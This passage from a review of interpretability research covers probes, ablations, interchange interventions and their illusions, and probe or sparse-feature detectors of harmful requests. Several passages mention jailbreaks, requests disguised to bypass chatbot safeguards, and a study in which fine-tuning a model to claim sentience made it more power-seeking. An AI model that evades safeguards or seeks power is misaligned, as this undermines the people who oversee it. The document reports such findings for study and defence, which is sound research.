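It is also unclear whether the head detects the main auxiliary or just the first one. These are always the same word in familiar sentences, so either kind of head would fit the definition. The neuron for "doctor" or "male" is ambiguous in the same way. The correlation with the hierarchical rule suggests that the head is informative about the model, but doesn't show what the head responds to.

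### Heads that suppress the rule they predict

To test whether hierarchical heads help models follow the nesting rule, Li and colleagues made every head attend equally to all the tokens available to it. This ablation removes any extra attention to violations, but a Transformer can in principle still follow the nesting rule with uniform attention. If the heads implement the rule, accuracy on the new strings should fall.

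The researchers classified heads by their behaviour on the new strings. Ablation lowered accuracy in models with violation-detecting heads, as expected, but raised it in models with sign-matching heads. Both kinds of head were associated with nesting, but the sign-matching heads suppressed it. Ablating one head at a time, or replacing its weights with their average over the dataset, gave the same pattern.

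Every new string ends at depth zero, so the last bracket never breaks the rule, and a sign-matching head puts its weight on brackets that don't break it. That may be why the head does harm. Li and colleagues suggest that such heads are a side effect of learning to nest, or that they malfunction on new strings. They reject the idea that the heads are left over from an earlier stage of training, because the heads were more common in models trained with weight decay, which tends to remove unneeded components.

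This challenges causal explanations less directly than it first appears to. The predictions used heads classified on familiar strings, and ablating either kind of head, grouped this way, tended to reduce accuracy on new strings. A quarter of the heads that were sign-matching on familiar strings also consistently favoured violations on new ones. In the English task, ablating the predictive heads changed accuracy on new sentences by less than one percentage point on average. Li and colleagues present the suppression as proof that heads can predict a behaviour without causing it, not as a general result.

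The researchers also found that making attention uniform reduced accuracy on familiar strings by only 0.6% on average but had large effects on new ones. Across models, the two effects were only weakly correlated (ρ = 0.24, where 1 would mean identical rankings of the models). The researchers suspect that models have backup mechanisms that compensate for the loss on familiar strings but are unreliable elsewhere. If so, an ablation that has no effect on familiar data is weak evidence that a component is unimportant.

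### Is prediction enough?

Li and colleagues argue that predicting behaviour on unseen data is a worthwhile goal for interpretability, whether or not the explanation behind the prediction describes the mechanism. They say that several causal explanations often fit the same experiments, and that telling them apart takes precise, resource-intensive ablations. Proposed mechanisms also often fail to carry over to new settings. On this view, a head that reliably indicates nesting is useful even if it plays no causal role in the model's behaviour.

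*Transformers are uninterpretable with myopic methods* (2023) points out that a model's output may not depend on its attention patterns, even when those patterns are readable. Its examples come from models trained on brackets. In one, a four-layer model with over 96% accuracy on familiar data, all the interpretable patterns were misleading. This doesn't refute a correlation across models, but it means that no one can confidently identify a single model's rule from its attention patterns.

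Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026) raise a more general objection in *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*. Observation alone can't show whether one thing causes another or a third thing causes both. They argue that success on one test supports a broader conclusion only if researchers can rule out internal explanations that would also pass that test but fail on the real target. A developer who doesn't know why a signal works can't predict when it will fail.

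In the bracket experiment, depth and weight decay affect both the heads and the rule, so these settings could explain the association between them. Testing on unseen combinations of the two settings reduces this concern. All the models in each test group had the same depth and weight decay, so the AUC of 0.73 can't come from those settings. But it is lower than 0.85, and a different kind of training data could weaken the association further.

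Defenders of causal tests can also object that making all attention uniform is a crude intervention. Huang and colleagues instead changed one hypothesised variable at a time and got useful predictions on altered prompts. However, causal evidence doesn't guarantee generalisation either. Joshi and colleagues give the example of an intervention that makes a chatbot refuse requests. Its success under the conditions tested doesn't show that it will work on new attempts to get round the chatbot's safeguards. A causal account does indicate which changes to test, but researchers may find a correlation long before they have such an account.

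### From small models to large ones

Li and colleagues' largest models had about 19 million parameters, and the bracket models had at most 153,000. Li and colleagues expect the approach to be harder to extend to large models, where single heads matter less. Few developers can afford to train dozens of large models to learn which internal patterns go with which behaviour.

In *Diagnosing Generalization Failures from Representational Geometry Markers*, Chou, Kirsanov and colleagues (2026) got round this by using image networks that others had already trained. They measured the shape of the cloud that each class of familiar photographs forms in a network's activations. In small experiments, networks that compressed these clouds too much did worse on new classes, as measured by a linear probe on the activations. The researchers then examined 20 network designs, each publicly available in an older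 and a newer version pretrained on ImageNet, a large photograph collection. The newer version was always more accurate on ImageNet.

For the 14 designs where the measurements gave a clear result, choosing by them identified the version that did better on other datasets in 92 of 126 comparisons, or 73%. Chou and colleagues report 37% for choosing by ImageNet accuracy, although that figure appears to cover all 20 designs. But by their results, always choosing the older version would have been right in 85 of the same 126 comparisons, or 67%. The measurements favored the newer version for only one design. They also failed to carry over to photographs with added noise or other corruption, where ordinary test accuracy was the best predictor.

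The best forecasts of how fine-tuning will generalise in language models may not need activations. In *Predicting how model propensities generalize out of distribution*, Hunter, Terry and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned three models with 9 to 120 billion parameters to show one trait, and measured how much their other traits changed. For example, training a model to claim that it is sentient often made it more power-seeking. Running the same fine-tuning on the other two models best predicted the changes in the third (ρ = 0.71). Instructing a model to show the trait, which takes less compute, gave a correlation of 0.58, and asking Claude Opus 5.5 to predict the changes gave about 0.35. None of these methods uses a model's internals, and Hunter and colleagues still describe generalisation as hard to predict.

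### Counting features in text with typing errors

A signal that warns about individual inputs would not require a population of models. In *At the Edge of Understanding* (ICML 2026), Suresh, Stanley and colleagues looked for such a signal in the number of SAE features that an input activates. They hypothesized that unfamiliar text produces unusual activation patterns in a model, which an SAE can reconstruct only with more features or larger errors.

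To get text that was definitely unfamiliar, they trained a 25-million-parameter version of the language model GPT-2 on simple children's stories without typing errors, then added errors by swapping neighbouring letters, hitting a nearby key or changing capitals. The SAE had also been trained only on clean stories. Text with an error in every word activated nearly 30% more SAE features at the sixth layer.

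Suresh and colleagues combined the two signs of unfamiliarity in an "energy score". In the notation used earlier for SAEs, it is

F(x) = ‖x − x̂‖² / s + Σ fᵢ(x) log((1 − pᵢ)/pᵢ).

The first term is the error in the rebuilt activation divided by s, the SAE's median error on its training data. In the second term, pᵢ is how often feature i is active in that data. Rare features count for more. A feature active 1% of the time adds about 4.6 times its strength, while one active half the time adds nothing.

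They compared the score with two baselines. Entropy measures how uncertain the model is about the next token. The Mahalanobis distance is how far an activation lies from the average, allowing for the normal spread in each direction, and requires no SAE. These are the AUCs for telling text with errors from clean text:

| Method | Errors in 20% of words | Errors in 80% of words |
|---|---|---|
| Energy score | 0.815 | 0.999 |
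| Mahalanobis distance | 0.762 | 0.982 |
| Entropy | 0.573 | 0.784 |

The SAE has a modest advantage when errors are sparse and almost none when they are common. The baselines did not include a spelling checker, which would be a natural competitor. All these comparisons use the small GPT-2 model. Typing errors were new to both the model and the SAE, so it is also unclear from these comparisons how much of the score reflects the model's difficulty and how much the SAE's.

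The researchers tested a large pretrained model, Llama 3.1 8B, by adding typing errors to MMLU exam questions and counting active features with an existing SAE for the model's 19th layer. Errors in 5% of words reduced accuracy from 66.7% to 51.0%, and the number of active features rose as the researchers added more errors. The effect was much smaller on a version of MMLU designed to exclude questions that models may have seen in training. Even errors in 75% of words reduced accuracy only from 53.7% to 46.3%, while the number of active features rose by about 10%. Some of the larger fall on the original MMLU may therefore come from disrupting wording that Llama had memorised.

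In these results, accuracy falls and feature counts rise as typing errors become more common. A user would need to know whether the questions with the most extra features are the ones Llama gets wrong, and the results don't show that. The AUCs in the table don't show it either, because they measure how well the score detects typing errors, not wrong answers.

Suresh and colleagues call the extra features spurious, but some may be useful. *Investigating Neurons and Heads in Transformer-based LLMs for Typographical Errors* (2025) identifies neurons and attention heads that help language models recover the intended word. If the extra features reflect that kind of repair, a high count could accompany a correct answer. Bandyopadhyay and Ekbal (2026) also report a sharp rise in active features when GPT-2 Small and Gemma-2B process unfamiliar inputs (*Sparse Semantic Dimension as a Generalization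 Certificate for LLMs*). Their clearest example is random noise, which is much easier to recognise as unfamiliar than a question with a few misspelt words.

The energy score also requires little understanding of what a model represents. Suresh and colleagues say it doesn't depend on any single feature being interpretable, and SAEs trained from different random starting points gave nearly the same results. The score is closer to a general measure of unusual activations than to Li and colleagues' hierarchical heads, which at least came from a hypothesis about the rule.

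The researchers then used SAE features to fine-tune Llama. As it answered questions about passages containing speech recognition errors, they trained it to bring its feature activations closer to the average for clean passages. The share of exactly correct answers on the passages with errors rose from 49.5% to 58.3%. It rose almost as much on clean passages, from 60.0% to 67.9%, so the gap narrowed by only about one percentage point. Most of the gain was evidently a general improvement at the task. We can't tell whether the SAE contributed to it without a comparison with ordinary fine-tuning on the same passages.

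The same technique had a larger effect on jailbreaks, which are prompts written to bypass a chatbot's safeguards. Llama complied with 46% of them before fine-tuning, and afterwards with 7% of those held out from training. Its MMLU accuracy fell by only 0.09%, and it refused no more harmless requests than before. Here too, the researchers did not compare the technique with simply fine-tuning the model to refuse.

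## Checking that a model uses the representation that was found

Researchers who find a representation need to check whether the model uses it. In the bracket experiments, some of the attention heads that predicted the nesting rule actually suppressed it. In gpt-oss, swapping a set of directions changed the model's verdict on a program, but those directions did not indicate whether the verdict was right. Familiar data can make an unused representation look like one the model uses. On farm photographs, a probe for the animal's shape will agree with the cow classifier's answer almost every time, even if the classifier relies on grass.

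### Information that a probe can read

A probe is trained on its own data, so it may learn a task without much help from the model. Hewitt and Liang (2019) devised a test for this in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*. They used ELMo, an early language model that turns each word into a vector that depends on the surrounding sentence. Their probes predicted a word's part of speech from its vector, choosing among 45 tags such as singular noun or past-tense verb.

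In the control task, every word in the vocabulary gets a random tag and keeps it in every sentence. "Cat" might always count as a preposition. Language contains no such pattern for ELMo to learn, so a probe can succeed only by recognising each word and memorising its tag. Hewitt and Liang define

selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task.

| Probe | Real tags | Random tags | Selectivity |
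|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer of 1,000 units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| One hidden layer of 10 units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

The three probes are equally accurate on real tags. But the one with 1,000 hidden units can memorise almost any labelling of the vocabulary, so its 97.3% accuracy is weak evidence that ELMo represents parts of speech. Ranking layers by selectivity instead of accuracy can also reverse their order. A linear probe is slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2% against 96.6%) but more selective on the second (31.4 against 26.0). Hewitt and Liang suggest that the first layer may give probes easier access to word identity.

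Researchers still use such controls and adapt them to the shortcut they suspect. The probes in *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) predict whether an activation from a model's written reasoning will recover the answer when copied into another run. Activations from early in the reasoning succeed more often, so a probe could score well by detecting only the position. The researchers therefore trained control probes on labels shuffled among activations at the same position. The real probes' AUCs were higher than the controls' by an average of 0.284 in a Llama model and 0.263 in a Qwen model. On an easier parity task, where guessing gives 50%, *Refit the Probe* (2026) reports 49.8% to 50.2% for control probes and at least 99.97% for real probes.

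*Probing via Prompting* (2022) questions the assumption that accuracy on a control task comes from the probe alone. Its prompt-based probe got 74.48% of random tags right, which would make it the least selective probe in the comparison, but the paper's other tests suggested the opposite. Random tags depend on the word being tagged, and a model's activations usually contain that information, so they may contribute to the probe's accuracy.

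Even a perfectly selective probe does not show whether the model uses the information the probe reads. Joshi and colleagues give the example of a probe that predicts from one layer whether a chatbot will refuse a request. The probe's accuracy supports the claim that refusal can be decoded at that layer, but not that the layer computes refusal.

### Comparisons with random networks

The information may also have been in the input all along. A film review that contains "awful" is probably negative, and any network that keeps its words distinguishable will let a probe find that out. Méloux and colleagues therefore compare a trained model with copies of it that have random weights. If the probe does at least as well on c of B random copies as on the trained model, the p-value is

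p = (1 + c) / (B + 1).

With 100 copies, the smallest possible value is about 0.01.

They first probed BERT, a language model from 2018, for whether a film review was positive, using 1,000 sentences. The probe did much better than guessing at every layer, but it never did significantly better than on the random copies, although the gap widened in later layers. They then probed for parts of speech, using 500 sentences, and the probe did significantly better on BERT than on the random copies only in the middle layers. The other layers may well contain information about parts of speech, but a probe can get much of it from the words themselves.

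Their last experiment revisited an earlier finding that language models contain a kind of world map. A linear probe predicted the latitude and longitude of places from the activations of Pythia-160m, a small open model. This time the random copies kept the trained embeddings, the vectors that the model looks up for each token before its first layer. The embeddings alone explained about 45% of the variance in the coordinates. With random layers on top, this fell to about 38% by the last layer. The trained layers did slightly better than the random ones, and clearly better by the end. So Pythia's layers add something to the map, but much less than a comparison with guessing would suggest.

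The random copies of BERT and Pythia are useful for testing different things. Comparing a trained model with a fully randomised copy tests whether training mattered at all. If the copy keeps the trained embeddings, the comparison tests what the later layers contribute, which a researcher needs to know to locate a computation in a particular layer.

The same doubt applies to SAEs. Méloux and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Heap and colleagues in which SAEs produced apparently interpretable features from transformers with random weights. Researchers often grade a feature automatically, by how well a written description of it predicts when it is active on new text. According to Joshi and colleagues, who cite the same study, these scores can be high even for random structure. A random network still gives "Paris" its own vector, so a feature could respond to that vector and get an accurate label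 even though the network has learned nothing about Paris. A good score is therefore evidence about when a feature is active, but not about whether the model uses it.

### Interventions that create the effect

Researchers can test whether a model uses a representation by swapping part of an activation and checking whether the answer changes as predicted. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023) showed in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* that the answer can change as predicted even when the model was not using what the researcher swapped.

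Take an activation of two numbers, (d, m). On every input d is either 1 or −1, and m is 0. The rest of the model reads only m, so d has no effect on the output. Suppose a researcher looking for the representation of d tries the direction v = (1, 1)/√2, with (−1, 0) as the base and (1, 0) as the source. Their positions along v are −1/√2 and 1/√2, which differ by √2, so the swap produces

(−1, 0) + √2 × (1, 1)/√2 = (0, 1).

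The model now reads m = 1 instead of m = 0, and its output changes. If we exchange the base and source, the swap turns (1, 0) into (0, −1). The model never uses d, but its output therefore follows the source's value of d, just as it would if the model did use d.

Swapping d alone would give (1, 0), and swapping m alone would leave (−1, 0) unchanged, so neither changes the output. Swapping along the diagonal does, because it uses the difference in d to change m. Makelov and colleagues call d causally disconnected because it doesn't affect the output. They call m dormant because it can affect the output but has the same value for every input. No input produces the activation (0, 1), so the intervention has put the rest of the model out of distribution.

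Distributed alignment search can have this problem because it looks for whichever direction changes the output as predicted. Makelov and colleagues tested whether the problem occurs in a real model, GPT-2 Small. They used sentences that mention two names and then repeat one, where the model should give the other name next. After "Mary and John went out, and John gave a drink to", the right answer is "Mary". Earlier work had found that attention heads in layers 7 and 8 signal whether the repeated name came first or second, and that heads in layers 9 to 11 use this signal to pick the other name. The MLP in layer 8 (the part of the layer that processes each token separately) seemed to contribute almost nothing.

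Makelov and colleagues nevertheless ran the search on that MLP's 3,072 hidden numbers, and also on the residual stream, the running total to which every layer adds its output. The MLP compresses its hidden numbers into 768 outputs, so at least three quarters of the dimensions are disconnected. The table shows how much each swap reduced the model's preference for the right name. A reduction above 100% means the model prefers the wrong name on average.

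| What the researchers swapped | Reduction in preference | Answers flipped |
|---|---|---|
| All of the MLP's hidden numbers | −8% | 0.0% |
| The direction found in the MLP | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| Only its connected part | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| The direction found in the residual stream | 140.7% | 74.8% |
| Only its connected part | 127.5% | 63.1% |

Swapping one direction in the MLP had a much larger effect than swapping the whole MLP. The same thing happens in the two-number example, where replacing the entire activation gives (1, 0) and changes nothing. Most of the MLP direction's effect disappeared once Makelov and colleagues removed its disconnected part. The direction in the residual stream kept nearly all of its effect, and further experiments supported its role in the model's computation. The method can therefore find variables the model really uses, but its success measure isn't enough to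 tell when it has.

The same algebra applies to editing facts. Some methods can make a model say that the Eiffel Tower is in Rome by slightly changing one weight matrix. Makelov and colleagues showed that swapping activations along one direction is roughly equivalent to such an edit. An edit can therefore succeed by opening a dormant pathway, which would explain an earlier finding that edits work even in layers where the fact doesn't seem to be stored.

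### The reply, and what is still in dispute

Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) defended the method in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*. The group includes the method's developers, and three of its members later worked on the study by Huang and colleagues that used the method to predict Llama's errors.

Wu and colleagues' main argument concerns the test that removes the disconnected part of a direction. They took a toy network from the original paper, which turns an input x into three hidden numbers (x, 0, x) and outputs twice the second plus the third, so the output is always x. Makelov and colleagues treat the third number as the one that really carries the signal, so the direction (0, 0, 1) should pass the test. But part of that direction, (0, −0.4, 0.8), has no effect on the output, because 2 × (−0.4) + 0.8 = 0. Removing it leaves (0, 0.4, 0.2).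 When Wu and colleagues replaced the value along this remainder in the x = 1 run with the value from the x = 5 run, the output rose from 1 to 1.8 instead of to 5. That is only 20% of the full effect, so the test would reject the right direction.

That figure depends on leaving the remainder at its reduced length. Makelov and colleagues define a swap with a direction of length 1, and stretching the remainder to that length restores the full effect, although according to a footnote in the reply, stretching would make matters worse. The test still fails with stretching, because the direction (1, 1, 0)/√2, which Makelov and colleagues call illusory in this network, also keeps its full effect. Without stretching, that direction keeps 40%, more than the real one. The test works in the two-number example, where the connected part is m and swapping m does nothing, but it can't separate real from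 illusory directions in general.

Wu and colleagues also reject the distinction between illusory and real directions. They argue that inputs make activations vary in some directions that the next layer ignores, so a faithful representation will usually have a disconnected part. They regard the effects Makelov and colleagues found as facts about distributed representations, which interpretability methods ought to discover. Makelov and colleagues concede part of this for their toy network, where rotating the coordinates makes the illusory direction look like the real one. But they argue that in GPT-2 the equivalent rotation would have to mix the MLP with the residual stream, which are distinct components. They also expect nearly every MLP between two communicating components to contain a direction that appears to hold a copy of the signal, but think it implausible that nearly every one holds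 a real copy.

The two sides also interpret the GPT-2 results differently. Wu and colleagues consider flipping 4.2% of answers a failure to find anything, because the model does the task with 91.6% accuracy and their own studies routinely reach much higher flip rates, such as 85%. Makelov and colleagues reply that several components often share a signal, so removing nearly half of the model's preference with a single direction is a substantial effect, and three such directions together would change the answer.

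Requiring a high IIA would have excluded the MLP result, so the objection is valid in that case. But a high IIA doesn't rule out the problem in general, because the swaps in the two-number example work every time. The dispute has since narrowed, and Geiger, who co-wrote the reply, is also listed as an author of the 2024 conference version of the paper it criticises. The remaining disagreement is largely about what to call a pathway that a model has but doesn't normally use. Whether the model normally uses a pathway matters for predicting behaviour, because reading a dormant one won't reveal how the model reached its answer to an ordinary prompt. An unusual prompt might activate the dormant pathway without any intervention, but swaps on ordinary prompts can't show which prompts would.

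### Explanations that fit any network

DAS looks for straight directions, but some information may be stored in a more complicated way, so it seems reasonable to allow more flexible maps. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) examines the effect of allowing them. In its general version of the method, an invertible map φ rewrites an activation in new coordinates. The researcher swaps some of these coordinates between base and source, then applies the inverse map φ⁻¹ to get an activation the model can continue from. In DAS, φ is a rotation or reflection. Sutter and colleagues allow any invertible function, with a separate one for each layer.

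They proved that under five assumptions, some φ makes every swap turn out as a given algorithm predicts, whatever the algorithm:

- The possible inputs are countable, as texts and digital images are.
- Different inputs produce different activations at every layer.
- At every layer, each possible output has some activation that would produce it.
- The network's neurons can be divided up to match the order of the algorithm's steps.
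- The network gives the right answers on the task, and so does the algorithm.

The result depends mainly on the second assumption. If every activation identifies its input, φ can act as a lookup table. Swapping coordinates creates a combination that no input would produce, and φ⁻¹ can map that combination to an activation that gives the required answer. This works however the network computes its output. Sutter and colleagues describe it as an extreme form of overfitting.

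The assumptions are fairly mild. Sutter and colleagues show that transformers with random weights and unlimited numerical precision almost always satisfy the second one. The third can fail, because some models have outputs that no activation would make the most likely, but this seems rare in practice. The theorem guarantees that such a map exists, but not that anyone could learn it from a limited number of examples.

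Sutter and colleagues therefore tried to learn maps. In one task, a small network learned almost perfectly to decide whether two pairs of vectors were both equal or both unequal, that is, whether (x₁ = x₂) = (x₃ = x₄). With linear maps, swaps of the two inner comparisons worked well in early layers and much less well in the third, which would normally suggest that the network has finished with the comparisons by then. With non-linear maps, the swaps worked almost perfectly in every layer, so the results no longer indicated where the network uses the comparisons. On a network with random weights, the most flexible map still reached an IIA of over 80%.

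The results for language models were more extreme. Sutter and colleagues tested Pythia models of 31 million to 410 million parameters on the task of naming the right person. The algorithm has one inner variable, which records whether the repeated name came first or second. Only the two larger models learned the task, yet flexible maps reached an IIA of 100% on untrained models of every size. The theorem doesn't cover these untrained models, because it assumes that the network gives right answers and they can't do the task. A network can evidently have a perfect IIA without running the algorithm, or even being able to do the task.

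In a further experiment, however, the flexible map failed on the test sentences when they used different names from the training sentences. It had evidently learned something about particular names rather than about sentence order.

### What the evidence can separate

Statisticians call a quantity identifiable if the available observations would determine its value. Méloux and colleagues apply this standard to explanations and argue that many common interpretability tasks don't meet it, because several incompatible explanations fit equally well. More data of the same kind won't help choose between them. They illustrate the problem with a system that has two parallel pathways, each sufficient to produce the output.

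The cow classifier could work that way. Suppose it answers "cow" whenever it detects either a cow's shape or grass, and that the two always occur together on the farm. Ablating either representation alone changes no answers on farm photographs, because the other is enough. "It uses shape", "it uses grass" and "it uses either" are all consistent with these results. Preferring the simplest explanation rules out only the third, which is the true one. The three explanations also make different predictions about an empty meadow.

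Swapping representations can show whether a classifier uses grass or shape to recognize cows. The researcher copies the grass representation from the classifier's run on a pasture photograph into its run on a road photograph. If the classifier then answers "cow", that rules out the hypothesis that it uses shape. If copying the shape representation instead produces "cow", that rules out the hypothesis that it uses grass. The test works because the swap creates a combination that never occurs on the farm, but Makelov's illusion arises in the same way. The researcher also has to know which two representations to test, and finding them in a large network is an unsolved problem.

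Some ambiguity in how a dictionary represents a concept is harmless. A concept may occupy a block of several coordinates, and two SAEs or other dictionaries may arrange the inside of that block differently. Zaghw, Brendel and Reizinger (2026) proved in *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* that any invertible change within blocks preserves every causal explanation built on whole blocks. Moving coordinates to new positions also preserves these explanations, provided the researcher updates the record of which block stands for which concept. Any other invertible change breaks at least one of them.

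Zaghw and colleagues give an example of a harmful change of coordinates with two binary variables, x₁ and x₂. The new coordinates are y₁, which is 1 when x₁ and x₂ differ, and y₂ = x₂. Setting x₁ to 0 now requires copying y₂ into y₁ instead of fixing one variable at one value. Researchers who steer a concept should therefore intervene on its whole block of coordinates, because individual coordinates may mean something different in the next model they train. Zaghw and colleagues tested the transfer of interventions between models only on small autoencoders with synthetic data.

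### Limits, controls and new inputs

The simplest protection against a lookup table is to allow only linear maps, which have less capacity to memorise. In the Pythia experiments, the IIA of a linear map rose roughly in step with the accuracy of the 410-million-parameter model as it trained, whereas the IIA of an eight-layer non-linear map was nearly perfect from the start. But a linear map will miss a variable that the model stores non-linearly. It can also overfit, since its IIA was sometimes higher than the model's accuracy. Sutter and colleagues found the linear result intuitively more convincing but could give no formal reason for preferring it, and they recommend deciding case by case.

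Random controls show whether a result depends on what the model learned. They can take little compute, since twenty random copies are enough for a p-value below 0.05, and for an existing model a researcher can instead shuffle the labels or rotate the activations at random. When Campos and colleagues ran a control of this sort, replacing the located directions with random ones, the AUC fell. However, two incompatible explanations can both do better than a random control, as all three accounts of the cow classifier would.

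Testing on new inputs is more demanding, provided that the inputs are new in the right respect. The flexible maps in Sutter's experiments did well on test sentences that reused the training names but not on sentences with new names, so an ordinary random split would have missed the problem. In a comparable test, Huang and colleagues took linear directions they had found in Llama with ordinary names and used them to predict errors on Chinese names almost perfectly. The models and measures differ, so these results don't directly compare linear and non-linear maps. But Huang's result is much better evidence than a high IIA on familiar names that the directions reflect how Llama does the task.

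### Finding the inputs for which an explanation holds

An IIA of 75% could mean that an explanation is roughly right for all inputs, or that it is exactly right for some and wrong for the rest. In the second case, knowing which inputs it is right for might indicate when to trust it. *Bucketing the Good Apples* (Li, Tan and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to find these inputs. The method links two inputs that the model answers correctly if swaps between them work as predicted in both directions. It then searches for large groups in which at least 98% of pairs are linked, and trains a classifier to predict from an input's properties whether it belongs to such a group.

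Researchers trained GPT-2 Small to evaluate statements of the form "(A and B) or C". To test whether one location in the model held the final answer, they replaced its representation with the one from another input. The output matched the other input's answer about 78% of the time, an interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) of 0.78. The swaps worked mostly on inputs where "A and B" was false. The answer then depends only on C, so the location evidently held C and not the final answer. Repeating the procedure recovered the remaining steps. It also showed that the model doesn't compute "(A or C) and (B or C)", which testing outputs alone couldn't have ruled out because it always gives the same answers.

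In a second experiment, Gemma-2-2B read a list of ten statements such as "John fills a cup with beer" and answered a question about one of them. The hypothesis was that the model looks up an item by its position in the list. Swaps worked in both directions for only 24% of pairs. The hypothesis held for the first three positions and the last one, but failed for those in between. The IIA was 90% on new inputs selected by a classifier that used only the position, an obvious property of the input, and 98% on those selected by one that used SAE features from inside the model.

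High agreement within a group can also be uninformative. Li, Tan and colleagues applied the method to a direction in Llama-3.1-8B meant to represent the language spoken in a city. Its overall IIA was 14.3%. IIA reached about 98% within the groups of English-speaking and Spanish-speaking cities, but swapping the language of Madrid with that of another Spanish-speaking city should leave the answer unchanged, so an intervention that did nothing would also score high. They rightly conclude that the direction does not represent language in general.

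A classifier that recognises where an explanation stops holding could warn users about unfamiliar inputs. So far, Li, Tan and colleagues have tested theirs only on new inputs of a familiar kind. They also left out every input that the model gets wrong, so the results don't show whether the model is more likely to be wrong when the explanation fails.

### Guarantees about a measured score

Researchers usually report IIA as a single number from a finite sample of swaps, and they may stop sampling when the number looks good. Asiaee (2026), in *Certified Interventional Fidelity*, supplies error bounds that allow for this. The researcher first states which inputs and interventions the claim covers. The score is then an average over that population. For n swaps chosen in advance, a standard bound puts the true average within

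√(log(2/δ) / 2n)

of the measured one with probability at least 1 − δ. For 5,000 swaps and 95% confidence, that is 0.019. The bound doesn't hold if the researcher keeps checking and stops at a convenient moment. A stricter version holds at all sample sizes at once, at the cost of widening the margin to 0.046. Another version adapts to how much the scores vary and needed 10 to 30 times fewer swaps in Asiaee's experiments.

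One experiment tested simplified versions of a network that reads handwritten digits. The best version kept half of the 512 units in one layer. When each retained unit had a 10% chance of being swapped between two images, the simplified and full networks agreed 99% of the time, and 64 swaps were enough to certify that the true figure was at least 90%. When the chance was raised to 50%, agreement between the same two networks fell to 69%. A fidelity score is therefore hard to interpret unless the researcher reports how severe the interventions were.

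Asiaee also certified explanations of how GPT-2 Small names the right person. When the model ran on a corrupted prompt, restoring the normal activations of 13 attention heads recovered 97% of its usual preference for the right name, and 357 samples were enough to certify a recovery of at least 95%. But restoring just three heads recovered 96%, so even certified scores barely differ between a small explanation and a much larger one.

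Asiaee distinguishes this estimation problem from identification. The bounds show how well an explanation scores on the stated population, not whether it captures the causal structure of interest. Sutter's flexible maps could be certified even on untrained networks, as long as the sentences used familiar names. The guarantee also applies only to the stated population, so an IIA certified on prices in dollars is not guaranteed for prices in pounds.

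## Detecting harmful requests with probes and sparse features

People word harmful requests to a chatbot in many ways and keep finding new ones, so an explanation verified only on familiar inputs is of limited use for detecting them. A probe is an attractive detector because it is a small classifier that runs on activations the chatbot already computes, so it adds little computation. But the probe learns from a limited set of labelled requests and may pick up spurious cues in them. If SAE features correspond to the concepts a model uses, a detector built from a few relevant features might avoid those cues. Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues on Google DeepMind's mechanistic interpretability team tested this idea in 2025.

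### A few features or the whole activation

Their baseline was a dense probe, which is an ordinary linear probe with a weight for every number in the activation. Their sparse probes instead used between 1 and 50 features that an SAE computed from the activation. A dense probe has thousands of weights, so it can combine many weak cues that happen to correlate with harmful requests in the training data. The team assumed that harmful intent was a simple combination of a few concepts, such as danger and violence, and that an SAE would have features for them. If so, a probe restricted to a few features would rely on those concepts rather than the weak cues.

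The model was Google's open model Gemma 2 9B. The 4,046 training examples combined harmful requests from one public collection with ordinary instructions from another. The 3,850 shifted examples came from other collections, including one of harmless requests that chatbots often refuse because they sound harmful. The team also disguised some harmful requests with text meant to bypass a chatbot's safeguards. To make difficult harmless examples, it kept the alarming text but asked for something innocent, such as a word count. Some of the disguises and innocent tasks appeared only in the shifted set, so they were new to the probes, though not necessarily to Gemma. Disguised requests kept the label "harmful" even if Gemma would have complied.

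The dense probe had an AUC of 1.0 on the training examples and on 1,014 held-out examples of the same kind, and 0.999 on the shifted ones. Single features did much worse and could not fit even the training data. With about 20 features, a sparse probe was nearly perfect on familiar examples but did worse than the dense probe on shifted ones, the opposite of what the team had predicted. The size of this shortfall is less clear, because the team calls the difference distinct in its summary but reports in its detailed results that five or more features closed most of the gap.

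At first, the SAEs were also working on unfamiliar data, because their training text had not included Gemma's chat replies. The team suspected that the SAEs lacked features specific to conversation. Fine-tuning them on chats closed about half the gap between the sparse and dense probes. Training new SAEs entirely on chats did no better.

In another test, the team trained dense probes on activations rebuilt by the SAE. Compared with a probe on the original activations, these scored only 0.002 lower on familiar examples but 0.048 lower on shifted ones (0.039 with a fine-tuned SAE). The SAE was evidently discarding information that mattered mainly on unfamiliar requests, so testing only on familiar ones would have missed the loss.

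Smith and colleagues suggest several reasons for the sparse probes' failure. Harmful intent may not be a simple function of a few concepts in the model, since it depends partly on the judgement of whoever labelled the data. Or it may be simple, but the SAE learned the concepts imprecisely or missed some. An SAE may also represent spurious cues just as well as the real signal. In the cow example, the grass feature might well be the best single predictor on the farm photographs, and a probe limited to one feature would then use it. The team guesses that several of these problems occur together.

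The dense probe's score of 0.999 also left almost no room for a sparse probe to do better. The experiment could therefore show that SAE features were unnecessary for this task, but could hardly have shown that they worked better.

### Other tasks and other shifts

In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) looked for conditions that would make any advantage of sparse autoencoders easier to see. They collected 113 yes-or-no tasks, such as whether a headline appeared on the front page or whether an athlete plays basketball, and probed the activations of Gemma-2-9B. They then repeated the core experiments on Llama-3.1-8B.

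They imagined two researchers, one with five ordinary probing methods and the other with the same five plus SAE probes. Each picks whichever method does best on validation data, and they then compared the two researchers' results on test data. This avoids the common error of trying many SAEs and reporting whichever does best on the test. With plenty of balanced data, the second researcher chose an SAE probe for 14 of the 113 tasks and got a slightly lower average AUC than the first. SAE probes also brought no meaningful improvement when there were few training examples or when one answer was much rarer than the other. Nor did an SAE probe meaningfully improve on an ordinary linear one in a direct comparison where some of the training labels were deliberately wrong.

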